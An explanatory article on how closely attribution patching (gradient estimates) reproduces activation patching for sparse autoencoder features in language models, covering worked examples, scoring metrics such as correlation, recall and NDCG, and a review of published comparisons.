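# How well attribution patching reproduces activation patching for sparse autoencoder and transcoder features

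## What do activation patching and attribution patching compute for a dictionary feature?

Activation patching and attribution patching measure how much one internal part of a language model contributes to its output. Activation patching changes that part, runs the model again and records how much the output changes. Attribution patching skips the extra run and estimates the change from the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as each internal number changes. Researchers use both methods to find circuits, the small sets of parts that together produce some behavior of the model. Here, the parts are features, which are directions inside the model that a separate, smaller network has learned.

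Most language models are transformers. A transformer converts each token of its input (a word or a piece of one) into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. The vector that runs through the stack at one token position is called the residual stream. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between positions, and an MLP layer, a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. The Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability papers, describes each layer as taking a linear projection of the stream as input and adding its result back to the stream. After the last block, the model turns the stream into a logit, or raw score, for each possible next token. An activation is any of the vectors along the way, such as the stream after a block or the output of a layer.

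### Features as units

The obvious unit to patch would be a neuron, a single coordinate of an activation. The trouble is that one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Input Activations*, put this down largely to superposition: a model has to represent far more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the overlap. It rewrites an activation x as a weighted sum of many learned directions, most of which have weight zero on any given input. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the result as

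x = Σ f_i v_i + b + e

Here the unit vector v_i is the direction of feature i, and f_i is its coefficient on this input. The vector b is a constant. The equation holds exactly because the error term e includes everything the dictionary fails to reconstruct. This error was not negligible in the SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained, where it accounted for 1 to 15% of the variance of x.

The coefficients come from the SAE's encoder, which computes a score for every feature and then applies a selection rule. A ReLU rule keeps every positive score, a JumpReLU rule keeps the scores above a threshold learned for each feature, and a TopK rule keeps the k largest positive ones. The result can be very sparse. The public TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M, a small research model, select 16 of 32,768 features at each position, according to Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the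 Margin*. (A transcoder is a related dictionary that predicts an MLP layer's output from its input.)

Two results from Marks and colleagues favor features over neurons as units. People rated randomly chosen features at 52.8 out of 100 for interpretability on average, compared with 32.6 for neurons. On a grammar task, fewer than 100 features and error terms explained most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons explained only half. The second result is now weaker evidence for features, because Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about 100 MLP neurons are enough to control behavior on the same benchmark. The definitions below also apply to neurons if a coordinate axis replaces v_i.

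### The true effect

Both methods need a metric m, a single number read from the model's output. Marks and colleagues give the example of two inputs, "The teacher" and "The teachers", with m the log probability of "are" minus the log probability of "is". Take "The teacher" as the clean input and the plural as the contrasting one. For a feature i at some position and layer, activation patching computes

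true effect = m(clean run with f_i set to its patch value) − m(clean run)

A researcher runs the model on the clean input up to the chosen layer, writes x as the sum above, replaces the one coefficient, recomputes the sum and runs the rest of the model. The other coefficients in the sum stay at their clean values, and activations in later layers can change in response. This is equivalent to adding (f_patch − f_clean) v_i to x. Setting the patch value to zero subtracts the feature's clean coefficient times its direction. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out that such an intervention tests what a feature does once active, not which inputs activate it.

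The error term e has to stay fixed while the coefficient changes. If the researcher drops e, the model runs on an imperfect reconstruction, and the metric shifts before any patch. If the researcher recomputes e after the patch, as x minus the new reconstruction, the new error exactly cancels the patch, x returns to its old value, and every feature has an effect of zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to compute e once on the clean input and keep that value, so that the model with the SAE spliced in gives the same outputs as the original. Marks and colleagues also treat the error as a unit and measure its effect by patching e while leaving the features alone.

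The patch value determines what patching measures. Patching in values from the contrasting input shows which features carry the difference between the two inputs. A feature that signals "this is a noun" might have the same coefficient on "teacher" and "teachers", in which case its effect is exactly zero, however much the model depends on it. Setting the coefficient to zero instead measures what the model loses without the feature, so the noun feature may well score high. A plural feature is inactive on "The teacher", so zeroing it there does nothing, but patching in its value from "The teachers" may change the metric a lot. Marks and colleagues use contrasting values where they have paired inputs and zero where they have only one input. A third option, mean ablation, sets the feature to its average over some set of inputs.

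### The gradient estimate

Attribution patching replaces the second run with a straight-line prediction:

gradient estimate = (dm/df_i at the clean activation) × (f_patch − f_clean)

The second factor is the same change in the coefficient as before. The first is a slope, and the chain rule gives it a simple form. Raise f_i by a small amount t and hold the rest of the sum fixed. The activation x moves by t v_i. Write g for the gradient of m with respect to x, taken at the clean activation. The metric then moves by t times the dot product of g and v_i, to first order, so

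dm/df_i = g · v_i

One vector g thus supplies the slope for every feature in the dictionary, at the price of one dot product each.

We can compare the two methods on a two-dimensional activation x. The metric is linear in x with gradient g = (0.5, −0.2). The feature has direction v = (0.6, 0.8) and coefficient 3, and we set the coefficient to 0.

- Activation patching moves x by −3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−1.8, −2.4). The metric changes by 0.5 × (−1.8) + (−0.2) × (−2.4) = −0.9 + 0.48 = −0.42.
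- Attribution patching takes the slope g · v = 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14 and multiplies it by the change in the coefficient, −3. That is also −0.42.

The two numbers agree exactly because the metric is linear, so its slope is the same along the whole path. Real models have curvature, meaning that g changes as x moves, so the two numbers can differ.

A feature that is inactive in the clean run still has a gradient. Attribution patching uses the derivative of m with respect to f_i, which by the chain rule is g · v_i whether or not the feature is active. Readers often miss this because they confuse that derivative with the derivative of f_i with respect to x, which is zero for an inactive feature under a ReLU rule, since a small change in x usually leaves the feature's coefficient at zero. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) make the general point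 that the encoder, even one with a discontinuous threshold such as JumpReLU, determines the size of the edit but does not affect the output's gradient.

To continue the example, add a second feature with direction (0.8, −0.6), coefficient 0 on the clean input and coefficient 2 on the contrasting one. Its slope is 0.40 + 0.12 = 0.52, and its gradient estimate is 2 × 0.52 = 1.04. Activation patching gives 1.04 as well. Under a TopK rule the new arrival does not push another feature out either, since the patch holds the other coefficients at their clean values. So a selection rule at the patched layer is no obstacle to estimating a feature's effect on the output. (When the quantity of interest is the coefficient of a later feature, that later feature's selection rule does lie on the path.)

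*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025), a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, distinguishes the slope from the full product. The slope alone picks out features that could cause an output if someone turned them up, while the product picks out features that are also active on the prompt and so may have caused it. The post's own formula ignores the encoder and replaces the change in f_i with the projection of the activation onto the feature's direction, minus the average projection. Its scores are not interchangeable with those from the standard formula, because an activation can have a sizeable projection onto the direction of a feature whose coefficient is zero.

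The gradient estimate for patching the whole activation x to its contrasting value is g · (x_patch − x_clean). Because this estimate is linear, substituting the SAE's sum for both activations splits it exactly into the estimates for each feature and for the error term. True effects need not add up this way, because two features can interact in later layers.

The error term also complicates computing the slopes with automatic differentiation. If the code defines e as x minus the reconstruction, raising f_i changes the reconstruction and e by equal and opposite amounts, so the computed gradient is zero for every feature. Marks and colleagues prevent this by treating e as a constant. Because this also cuts off part of the gradient to earlier layers, they pass the gradient at x directly back to those layers, bypassing the dictionary. With both adjustments, a single backward pass gives correct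 slopes for the dictionaries at every layer.

### Where the method came from, and what it saves

Nanda proposed attribution patching in *Attribution Patching*, for attention heads, neurons and whole layers. He tested it on a pair of prompts about John and Mary in which GPT-2 Small has to name the person who receives a bag. His convention is the reverse of the one used here, because he patches values from the clean prompt into the run on the corrupted prompt and takes the gradient at the corrupted activation. If the metric is linear, the swap only flips the sign of the estimate. If the metric is curved, the swap can also change the estimate's size, so comparing results from the two conventions takes some care. Marks and colleagues applied attribution patching to SAE features in 2024, on Pythia-70M, but for their main experiments they preferred integrated gradients, which averages the gradient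 at several points and takes more compute.

People use attribution patching because it needs far less compute than activation patching. Activation patching takes a separate forward pass for every unit, so its compute grows with both the number of units and the number of prompts, as *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) explains. Attribution patching takes two forward passes, to record the clean and contrasting activations, and one backward pass for the gradient. (Patching to zero needs no contrasting run, so one forward pass is enough.) Nanda calculated the speedup for GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt. The model has 1,200 attention heads, so patching each head at each position takes 120,000 forward passes. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so attribution patching takes the equivalent of roughly four forward passes, which makes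 it about 30,000 times faster.

The gap matters more for dictionaries because they have so many units. Marks and colleagues trained 19 SAEs on Pythia-70M, a very small model, and the average numbers of active features they report add up to about 1,860 per token. Zeroing each active feature at each token separately would take more than 18,000 forward passes for a ten-token sentence. On Gemma-2-2B, a larger model from Google, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports between 10,700 and 31,100 features per example whose coefficients differ between the clean and contrasting inputs. Dupre la Tour and Mossing typically work with an SAE of 2 million features, and they rule out running a forward pass for each one because it would take too much compute.

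The gradient estimate still doesn't replace activation patching. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, call activation patching the gold standard and treat any gap between the two numbers as the estimate's error. Nanda also offered attribution patching as a quick way to generate hypotheses, by ranking everything by its gradient estimate and then running activation patching on the top of the list. The second step exposes features whose estimates are too large, but it misses important features whose estimates are too small to reach the top of the list. Nanda therefore considered false negatives the more serious mistake.

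## How should agreement between the two methods be scored?

Suppose a researcher has run both methods on the same features, so that each feature has a true effect and a gradient estimate. Papers often condense the comparison into one number, usually a correlation. That number can be close to perfect even though the estimates bury an important feature, which is the mistake Nanda worried about most. Six features are enough to show this:

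| Feature | True effect | Gradient estimate | True rank | Estimated rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.2 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.6 | 4 | 3 |
| E | 0.1 | 0.1 | 5 | 5 |
| F | 0.05 | 0.05 | 6 | 6 |

Every estimate is exact except B's, which is a fifth of the true value. This moves B, the second most important feature, down to fourth in the estimated ranking.

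### Correlation and slope

Pearson correlation measures how close the pairs of numbers come to lying on a straight line. Write t_i for the true effects, e_i for the estimates, and t̄ and ē for their averages. Then

r = Σ(t_i − t̄)(e_i − ē) / √(Σ(t_i − t̄)² · Σ(e_i − ē)²)

For the six features, r = 0.997. It is this high mostly because of A, which lies so far from both averages that it contributes 83% of the sum in the numerator. Without A, r is 0.57. When a few features have much larger effects than the rest, Pearson correlation depends mostly on those few.

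Multiplying every estimate by ten would leave r unchanged, so some papers also report the slope of the fitted line, which depends on scale. In the example, the line that predicts estimates from true effects has a slope of 1.01. But slopes are easy to misread. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared the two methods on edges (connections between two components) in a small model that completes Python docstrings. They found an R² (the square of r) of 0.27 and a slope of 0.531, and took the slope as a sign that attribution patching doubles the apparent size of effects.

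The slope doesn't support that conclusion. There are two least-squares lines, one predicting true effects from estimates and one predicting estimates from true effects, and their slopes multiply to R². If one slope is 0.531, the other is 0.27 / 0.531, or about 0.51. By the same reasoning, we would conclude from the second slope that attribution patching makes effects look half as large as they are. Both slopes are well below 1 because the points scatter widely. The ratio of the two standard deviations is a better check on overall scale. It is 0.531 / √0.27, or about 1.02, so the two sets of scores had almost the same spread. Syed and colleagues did find real overestimates when they traced a few outlying edges individually, but this doesn't show that attribution patching overestimates effects in general.

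Despite the weak correlation, the estimates were good at finding circuits. Syed and colleagues took three tasks for which earlier researchers had worked out a circuit and ranked all edges by the size of the estimate. They scored the ranking by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen circuit edge ranks above a randomly chosen edge outside the circuit. Attribution patching scored highest on two of the three tasks, ahead of ACDC, an automated search that uses activation patching. The two results are compatible because a high score only requires circuit edges to rank above the rest, and the estimated sizes can still be far off. The reference circuits also came from researchers rather than from activation patching scores, so a high score is only indirect evidence that the two methods agree.

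### Rankings

Spearman correlation is Pearson correlation applied to ranks. With no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd_i² / (n(n² − 1)), where d_i is the difference between a feature's two ranks and n is the number of features. B is off by two places, and C and D by one each, so the Spearman correlation is 1 − 36/210 = 0.83. Kendall correlation compares the order of each pair of features. Of the 15 possible pairs, 13 are in the right order and two (B with C, B with D) are reversed, so the Kendall correlation is (13 − 2)/15 = 0.73. In both measures, two features that swap places at the bottom of the list lower the score as much as two that swap at the top.

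Researchers who only want the most important features can use top-k overlap, the share of the true top k that also appears in the estimated top k. In the example it is 1 of 2 at k = 2, 2 of 3 at k = 3 and 4 of 4 at k = 4, so the choice of k matters. NDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain), a score from research on search engines, also takes position into account. It gives each item in the estimated top k a gain, divides the gain by log₂(position + 1), adds up the results and divides by the total for a perfectly ranked list. The gain can be the true effect itself, or 1 for members of the true top k and 0 for everything else. At k = 3 the example scores 0.98 with the first kind of gain, because A dominates again, and 0.77 with the second, so readers need to know which gain a paper used to interpret its NDCG.

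Zhang and Wang computed several of these measures for attention heads. Their tasks were naming an indirect object (as in Nanda's prompts about John and Mary), completing a range of years with a later year, and completing a factual statement. Their NDCG values fit the yes/no gain, since their 0.87 is the score of a list with only its fifth place wrong.

| Model and task | Heads | Kendall | NDCG at 5, prompts averaged first | Top-5 overlap, averaged over single prompts |
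| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, indirect object | 144 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 88% |
| GPT-2, years | 144 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 70% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 384 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 82% |
| Pythia-410M, years | 384 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 74% |
| Gemma-2-2B, indirect object | 208 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 87% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 208 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 1,024 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 78% |

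Pythia-410M has the lowest Kendall correlation on the indirect-object task, at 0.35. This means that attribution patching orders about two-thirds of the pairs of heads correctly, compared with half for random guessing. It still finds all five of the most important heads, so most of the ordering errors must be among lower-ranked heads, many of which have very little effect.

Overlap can be high even when the gradient estimate misses an important head. In a case study of GPT-2 on the indirect-object task, Zhang and Wang found an overlap of 95% at k = 20. The one missing head was L4H11, which helps the model detect repeated names. It ranks 7th by true effect but 27th by gradient estimate, because the estimate is 4.4 times too small.

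### Sizes, signs and missed features

Mean absolute error is the average size of the difference between estimate and true effect, here 0.8/6 = 0.13. It is in the units of the metric, so comparing it across models or tasks requires a relative error, which papers define differently. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* divides the summed absolute errors by the summed absolute true effects, which gives 0.8/12.55 = 6.4%. Zhang and Wang average the absolute errors of the five components with the largest true effects and divide by the range of the true effects, which gives 0.16/9.95 = 1.6%. Both percentages describe the same mistake, the error on B, which is 80% of B's own effect.

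Estimates with a lower average error can still miss more of the largest effects. In one test on attention heads in Qwen3-8B, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* compared two ways of choosing which estimates to replace with exact measurements. The one with an 11% lower mean absolute error recovered 97.0% of the ten largest effects, while the other recovered 99.2%.

Sign agreement is the share of features whose estimated effect has the same sign as the true effect. It is perfect in the example. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, describe a failure that sign agreement would detect. They patched whole layers of two robot-control models, and one test reversed the directions in an instruction, for example by replacing "right" with "left". At several layers of one model, activation patching gave clearly negative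 effects where the gradient estimates were slightly positive. Sign agreement is most informative for features above some minimum effect size, since the sign of a tiny effect may be rounding noise.

Recall at a threshold is the share of truly important features that the estimates also mark as important. With a threshold of 0.5, features A to D are important and the estimates for A, C and D pass, so recall is 3 of 4 and B is a false negative. Top-4 overlap on the same data was 4 of 4, because B's estimate is still the fourth largest. The right choice depends on how the researcher builds the circuit. Someone who keeps every feature above a cutoff needs recall, while someone who keeps a fixed number of features needs overlap. (What a missing feature does to the finished circuit is a separate question.)

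Researchers who verify candidates with activation patching can use a lower cutoff for the estimates than for the true effects. A cutoff of 0.15 would recover B without including E or F. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, ran activation patching on components in order of estimated effect and counted the forward passes needed to find the top x components by true effect. Finding the top two features in the example takes four checks, whereas a perfect ranking would need two. This may be the most practical measure, because it shows how much extra compute a bad estimate requires.

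### Choices that move the score

The same estimates can score very differently depending on which features the comparison includes. A feature that is inactive on both the clean and the contrasting input has a true effect of zero and an estimate of zero, so the two methods agree on it automatically. Most features are like this. In the Pythia-70M SAEs, for example, at most 32 of the 32,768 features can have a nonzero effect at any one position (16 from each input). Other features may have effects so small that rounding error decides their order. Here is what happens to the example if 994 features of either kind join the original six (tied features share a rank):

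| Features compared | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall | Mean absolute error | Relative error (sum over sum) | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The original six | 0.997 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 6.4% | 3 of 4 |
| Plus 994 with zero effect and zero estimate | 0.997 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 | 0.0008 | 6.4% | 3 of 4 |
| Plus 994 with tiny values in unrelated order | 0.997 | about 0.02 | about 0.01 | 0.0008 | 6.4% | 3 of 4 |

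Spearman correlation can take almost any value, even though the estimates for the six features that matter haven't changed. Mean absolute error shrinks towards zero in both cases. In their test on SAE features, Zhang and Wang kept every feature with a true effect larger than 10⁻⁸. This threshold removes exact zeros but probably little else, because single-precision arithmetic can't resolve a difference that small in a number near 1.

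Computing one correlation across all layers can hide disagreement within each layer. Suppose one layer has two features with true effects 1 and 2 and estimates 2 and 1, and another has true effects 11 and 12 and estimates 12 and 11. The correlation is −1 within each layer but 0.98 when the layers are pooled, because the estimates correctly identify which layer has larger effects. Pooling can also make agreement look worse than it is in most layers. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) reports Pearson correlations on 100 indirect-object prompts of 0.98 for attention outputs and 0.20 for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Small, and 0.006 for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large. The paper's plots for GPT-2 Large show a clear mismatch at the first MLP layer, so the near-zero correlation may be a poor measure of agreement in the other MLP layers.

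The mix of inputs matters too. For the robot model that did badly in Wulff and Cangelosi's comparison, Pearson correlation was 0.09 and Spearman 0.10. Leaving out the reversed directions raised Spearman to 0.25 but left Pearson at 0.10. (The other model scored 0.95 and 0.97.)

Averaging over prompts before comparing can also make the estimates look more accurate than they are on single prompts, because errors of opposite sign cancel and only errors that recur in the same direction remain. On factual statements, Gemma-2-2B has an NDCG of 1.00 after averaging, but on single prompts fewer than half of the true top five heads appear in the estimated top five. The averaged list could therefore be trusted for studying how the model handles facts in general, but not for explaining one answer.

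Absolute values complicate this further. If a feature has an effect of +1 on one prompt and −1 on another, the absolute value of its average effect is 0, but the average of its absolute effects is 1. Kramár and colleagues define the true contribution in the first way and the estimate in the second. They did this deliberately so that important components wouldn't cancel out of the estimated list, which makes sense for screening. But it is an unfair test of agreement, because an estimate that was exactly right on both prompts would still look wrong. Absolute values also hide sign errors, so an estimate of +0.3 for a true effect of −0.3 would count as perfect.

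The error also depends on the patch value, but not in a consistent direction. Zhang and Wang report that the median error for GPT-2's attention heads on the indirect-object task is 4.9% when the patch comes from another prompt and 13.2% when it is zero. For Pythia-410M, the median error is higher with a patch from another prompt (13.3%) than with zero (9.4%). The output metric seems to matter less, at least among the usual choices. For a sample of 128 neurons in Pythia-410M, the error was 33% with a raw logit, 39% with a logit difference and 41% with a log probability, with overlapping confidence intervals.

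KL divergence, a popular metric, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Some researchers measure divergence from the clean run's output because this works for any task. But the clean run's divergence from itself is zero, the lowest possible value, so the gradient there is also zero. As Syed and colleagues point out, attribution patching then cannot work. However large the true effects are, every gradient estimate is zero, recall is zero, and the correlation is undefined. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) avoids this problem by using integrated gradients, since the gradient is generally nonzero away from the clean run. *Beyond Patching* (2026) also describes combining KL divergence with integrated gradients, which it considers useful because researchers often judge finished circuits by KL divergence too. Any comparison that uses this metric therefore tests integrated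 gradients, and its results don't carry over to the plain gradient estimate.

### What a study of features should report

Recall depends on how many important features get small estimates from attribution patching, so a study can only measure it by running activation patching on some low-estimate features as well as the top-ranked ones. If patching every feature would take too long, the best alternative is to patch a random sample of the low-estimate features, but the sample has to be large. Finding no important features in a sample of 300 only shows, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 1% of the low-estimate features are important, which could still be about 300 out of 30,000.

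A study of features should report at least the following:

- The metric, the patch value, the linearization point and the treatment of the error term.
- Which features entered the comparison, how many of them had a true effect of exactly zero, and how many exceeded the threshold for importance.
- Recall at that threshold, and how far down the estimated list a researcher has to go to find the features it misses.
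- Relative error and sign agreement for the features above the threshold, with the formula for relative error.
- A plot of true rank against estimated rank. Kramár and colleagues used one in which false negatives stand out as points far from the diagonal.
- Results for each layer and for single prompts as well as averages, with confidence intervals from resampling prompts. Features at the same layer and position share one gradient vector, so their errors aren't independent, and resampling features would make the intervals too narrow.

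## How closely do gradient estimates match the true effects of SAE features on the output?

Gradient estimates are close to the true effects of most SAE features when the edit is small and the SAE is in the middle layers of the model. They are less reliable in the first layers, for large edits, and for identifying the single most important feature. Most of the evidence comes from three studies. Marks and colleagues compared estimated and true effects in Pythia-70M to check the estimates they used to build their circuits. Zhang and Wang ran a short test on GPT-2 Small in a paper mostly about attention heads and neurons. Guo and colleagues tested features in four models with up to 9 billion parameters. None of these studies reported recall, so it is unclear how many important features the estimates miss.

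| Models | Where the SAEs sit | Prompts | Edit | Scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-70M | Attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream, all layers | 30, on verb agreement | Value from a contrasting input | Scatter plots |
| GPT-2 Small | Residual stream before blocks 5 and 9 | 50, on indirect objects | Value from a contrasting input | Pearson correlation, mean absolute error |
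| GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B | Residual stream, one middle layer per model | Up to 1,755, on seven to ten short tasks per model | Adding and subtracting the feature's direction, or setting the feature to zero | Slope, sign agreement, Pearson correlation, mean absolute error, top feature found |

### Patching in values from a contrasting input

Marks and colleagues used inputs such as "The athlete that the managers like", after which the model has to choose between "does" and "do". The contrasting input has "athletes" in place of "athlete". On 30 inputs, they computed the true effect and the gradient estimate for features and error terms at each token position, and plotted one against the other. (Features at the opening "The" have zero effect under both methods, because that word comes before the difference and its activations are the same in both runs.)

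Most attribution patching estimates were close to the true effects, but some were too small in the layer 0 MLP and the early layers of the residual stream. For one of their circuits, Marks and colleagues kept only features and error terms with an effect above 0.1. With that cutoff, a layer 0 feature with a true effect of 0.15 would be left out if attribution patching underestimated it by half. The scatter plots don't show how often this happens, because no correlation or count of missed features is given. Integrated gradients tracked the true effects better in these layers, which explains why Marks and colleagues preferred that method.

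Zhang and Wang compared attribution patching with activation patching in GPT-2 Small, using public SAEs with 24,576 features. They included every feature with a true effect above 10⁻⁸. For the 2,476 such features at layer 5, the Pearson correlation was 0.9999 and the mean absolute error was 0.000048. For the 2,500 at layer 9, the correlation was 0.9996 and the mean absolute error was 0.000669.

Correlations this high imply small errors for the features with large effects. At layer 9, a straight line through the points leaves only 1 − 0.9996² = 0.08% of the variance unexplained, so the standard deviation of the scatter around the line is √0.0008 = 2.8% of the standard deviation of the true effects. At layer 5, the same calculation gives 1.4%.

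We can also use the mean absolute error to limit the number of false negatives. Multiplying it by the number of features gives the total error, which is 2,476 × 0.000048, or about 0.12, at layer 5. No single estimate can be off by more than the total. With a cutoff of 0.1, at most one feature could therefore have a true effect above the cutoff and an estimate of zero. At layer 9 the total is about 1.7, which leaves room for up to 16 such features among the 2,500. (A feature just above the cutoff could still slip below it because of a much smaller error.)

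These limits apply only to features with sizeable effects. The mean absolute error at layer 5 is 4,800 times the 10⁻⁸ floor, so the rank correlation could still be low despite the 0.9999 figure.

The number of features is also surprisingly small, at about 50 per prompt and exactly 50 at layer 9. An indirect-object prompt has around 15 tokens, and residual-stream SAEs typically activate dozens of features on each token. Zhang and Wang may have tested a single token position or capped the number of features at 50 per prompt. If they kept the 50 with the largest effects, the high correlations describe only the strongest features.

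### Turning a feature up and down

Guo and colleagues varied the size of the edit. They measured the log probability of the correct answer on tasks including naming a country's capital, adding two numbers and giving the last letter of a word. They divided this log probability by its standard deviation within each task to make effects comparable across tasks.

The test uses features selected without gradients, so it also includes features with small gradient estimates. One group has 380 feature–task pairs whose features had the largest coefficients in regressions that predict the metric. The other has 756 pairs chosen by FDFI, a statistical method for finding features whose activity varies with the model's output. Both groups are still narrower than the full dictionary because they leave out features that rarely fire or have no visible link to the answer.

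To steer with a feature, Guo and colleagues added a small multiple ε of its direction v to the residual stream at the last token of the prompt. They then subtracted the same amount instead, and computed

T = (m(x + εv) − m(x − εv)) / 2ε

T is the average slope of the metric between the two edited activations, and g · v is the gradient estimate of that slope. The study averages each over prompts before comparing them.

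In the smallest test, ε was a quarter of the activation's standard deviation along v across similar prompts. T and the gradient estimate had the same sign for all 380 regression-selected pairs. Regressing T on the estimate through the origin gave a slope between 0.997 and 1.000 in each model, with R² above 0.999. But the median change in the answer's probability was only 0.02 to 0.09%, depending on the model. Almost any smooth function is close to linear over such a short distance, so this result mainly confirms that the gradients are correct.

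Larger steps are a harder test of gradient estimates. The table covers the 756 pairs from FDFI, and each range gives the lowest and highest values across the four models. One "maximum" is a step equal to the feature's highest coefficient on any evaluation prompt.

| Step size | Same sign | Error above half the estimate | Estimate picks the top feature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 standard deviation | – | – | 28 of 28 |
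| 2 standard deviations | 99.6% | – | 27 of 28 |
| 5 standard deviations | 97.8% | – | 19 of 28 |
| 10 standard deviations | 94.2% | – | 17 of 28 |
| 1 maximum | 95–98% | 4–24% | 16 of 28 |
| 2 maximums | – | – | 10 of 28 |
| 5 maximums | – | 65–74% | 5 of 28 |

At one maximum, the estimates still have the right sign for nearly all pairs, and the median ratio of T to the estimate is between 0.965 and 1.006. At five maximums, the estimates are off by more than half for most pairs. They are somewhat more accurate for the regression-selected features, where they are off by more than half for 7–15% of pairs at one maximum and 39–60% at five.

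The failures at steps of five times a feature's maximum coefficient matter for steering, but much less for circuit discovery. Activation patching moves a coefficient between values it takes on real inputs, or from such a value to zero. Coefficients are never negative, so the change at any one position can't exceed the maximum. Steps five times that large changed the first token of the model's top answer in 30 to 68% of cases.

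The steering results also make the gradient estimate look more accurate than it would be for activation patching, because T combines two edits in opposite directions. Suppose moving a distance t along a feature's direction changes the metric by t + 0.5t². The slope at t = 0 is 1, so the gradient estimate of the change is t.

- For t = 1, the true change is 1.5 and the estimate is 1.
- For t = −1, the true change is −0.5 and the estimate is −1.

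Both estimates are off by 0.5, but T is (1.5 + 0.5) / 2 = 1, which matches the gradient exactly. The squared term, usually the main source of error, cancels out of T. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison doesn't assess the two edits separately. Averaging over prompts before the comparison can make the estimates look even more accurate than they are.

### Removing a feature

Setting a feature to zero is an edit in one direction only, so this kind of cancellation can't occur. Guo and colleagues zeroed one FDFI-selected feature at a time, at every position except the first token, and compared the true effect with the gradient estimate on each prompt. In one example, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Zeroing a particular feature raises the probability to 0.403, and the gradient estimate comes close to the actual change.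 The researchers picked this example after seeing their overall results, so the full set of comparisons is better evidence:

| Model | Feature–prompt pairs | Same sign, nonzero effects only | Pearson correlation | Mean absolute error | Error with other prompts' average gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Small | 1,795 | 92% | 0.94 | 0.026 | 0.054 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10,727 | 91% | 0.60 | 0.097 | 0.115 |
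| Gemma-2-9B | 29,180 | 93% | 0.57 | 0.082 | 0.091 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,782 | 97% | 0.97 | 0.009 | 0.032 |

The estimates have the right sign for more than 90% of nonzero effects in every model. Their sizes are accurate in GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.1-8B but not in the two Gemma models, where a correlation of about 0.6 leaves roughly two-thirds of the variance unexplained. (The Llama result is the least certain, because it rests on only 23 feature–task pairs.)

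An estimate can do well on signs and badly on correlation because sign agreement counts every nonzero effect equally, while the largest effects dominate the correlation. The Gemma estimates are therefore most likely far off in size for some of the strongest features, which matter most for a circuit. The study reports the average of the correlations for each task, so very poor results on one or two tasks could also explain the low correlation.

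The estimates in the last column use the average gradient of other prompts with the same task, answer and length. Using the prompt's own gradient instead cuts the error by about half in GPT-2 Small and about 70% in Llama-3.1-8B, but by only 16% and 10% in the Gemma models. Most of the Gemma error therefore remains even with the prompt's exact gradient at the clean value, which suggests that the gradient changes between the clean value and zero.

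Gradient estimates aren't worse for Gemma models in general. On factual prompts, Zhang and Wang's measure of error for the five attention heads with the largest effects was 61% in Gemma-2-9B and 53% in Llama-3.1-8B. For MLP neurons in Gemma-2-9B, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* reports a relative error (summed errors over summed effects) of 1.4 to 1.8%, using values from contrasting prompts. The low correlations may come from the particular SAEs or from the features that FDFI selected. FDFI selected many more feature–task pairs for the Gemma models (230 and 457) than for GPT-2 Small (46) or Llama-3.1-8B (23).

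### Finding the most important feature

A researcher who wants a short list of features needs the estimates to rank the right ones highest. In the three studies, the only direct evidence on this for SAE features is the last column of the steering table. Guo and colleagues took 28 model-task combinations, each with at least two FDFI-selected features, and checked whether the feature with the largest gradient estimate also had the largest T. Random guessing would succeed in about 3 of the 28.

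The estimates found the top feature every time for steps of one standard deviation, but in only 16 of 28 cases for steps of one maximum. At the larger step, the signs were still right for at least 95% of pairs and the median ratio was close to 1, but even a moderate error can swap two features with similar effects. The count may exaggerate the problem, since a near-tie counts as a failure. Ranking features by their total response to the step, instead of their response per unit of distance, raises the count to 18.

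The ranking results follow the same pattern as the zeroing results. At one maximum, the estimates found the top feature in all 4 Llama-3.1-8B tasks and 4 of 6 GPT-2 Small tasks, but in only 4 of 9 tasks for each Gemma model.

Even so, features with large estimates tend to have large effects. Guo and colleagues used gradient estimates on one group of prompts to choose sets of up to ten features, then zeroed each set on different prompts. They did the same with sets chosen by correlation, by a rank test, by regression coefficient and by FDFI. The gradient-based sets changed the metric more than the correlation, rank-test and regression sets in all 28 combinations of model and task. They also changed it more than the FDFI sets in 23 of the 28, although this advantage was not statistically clear once the researchers allowed for variation between tasks.

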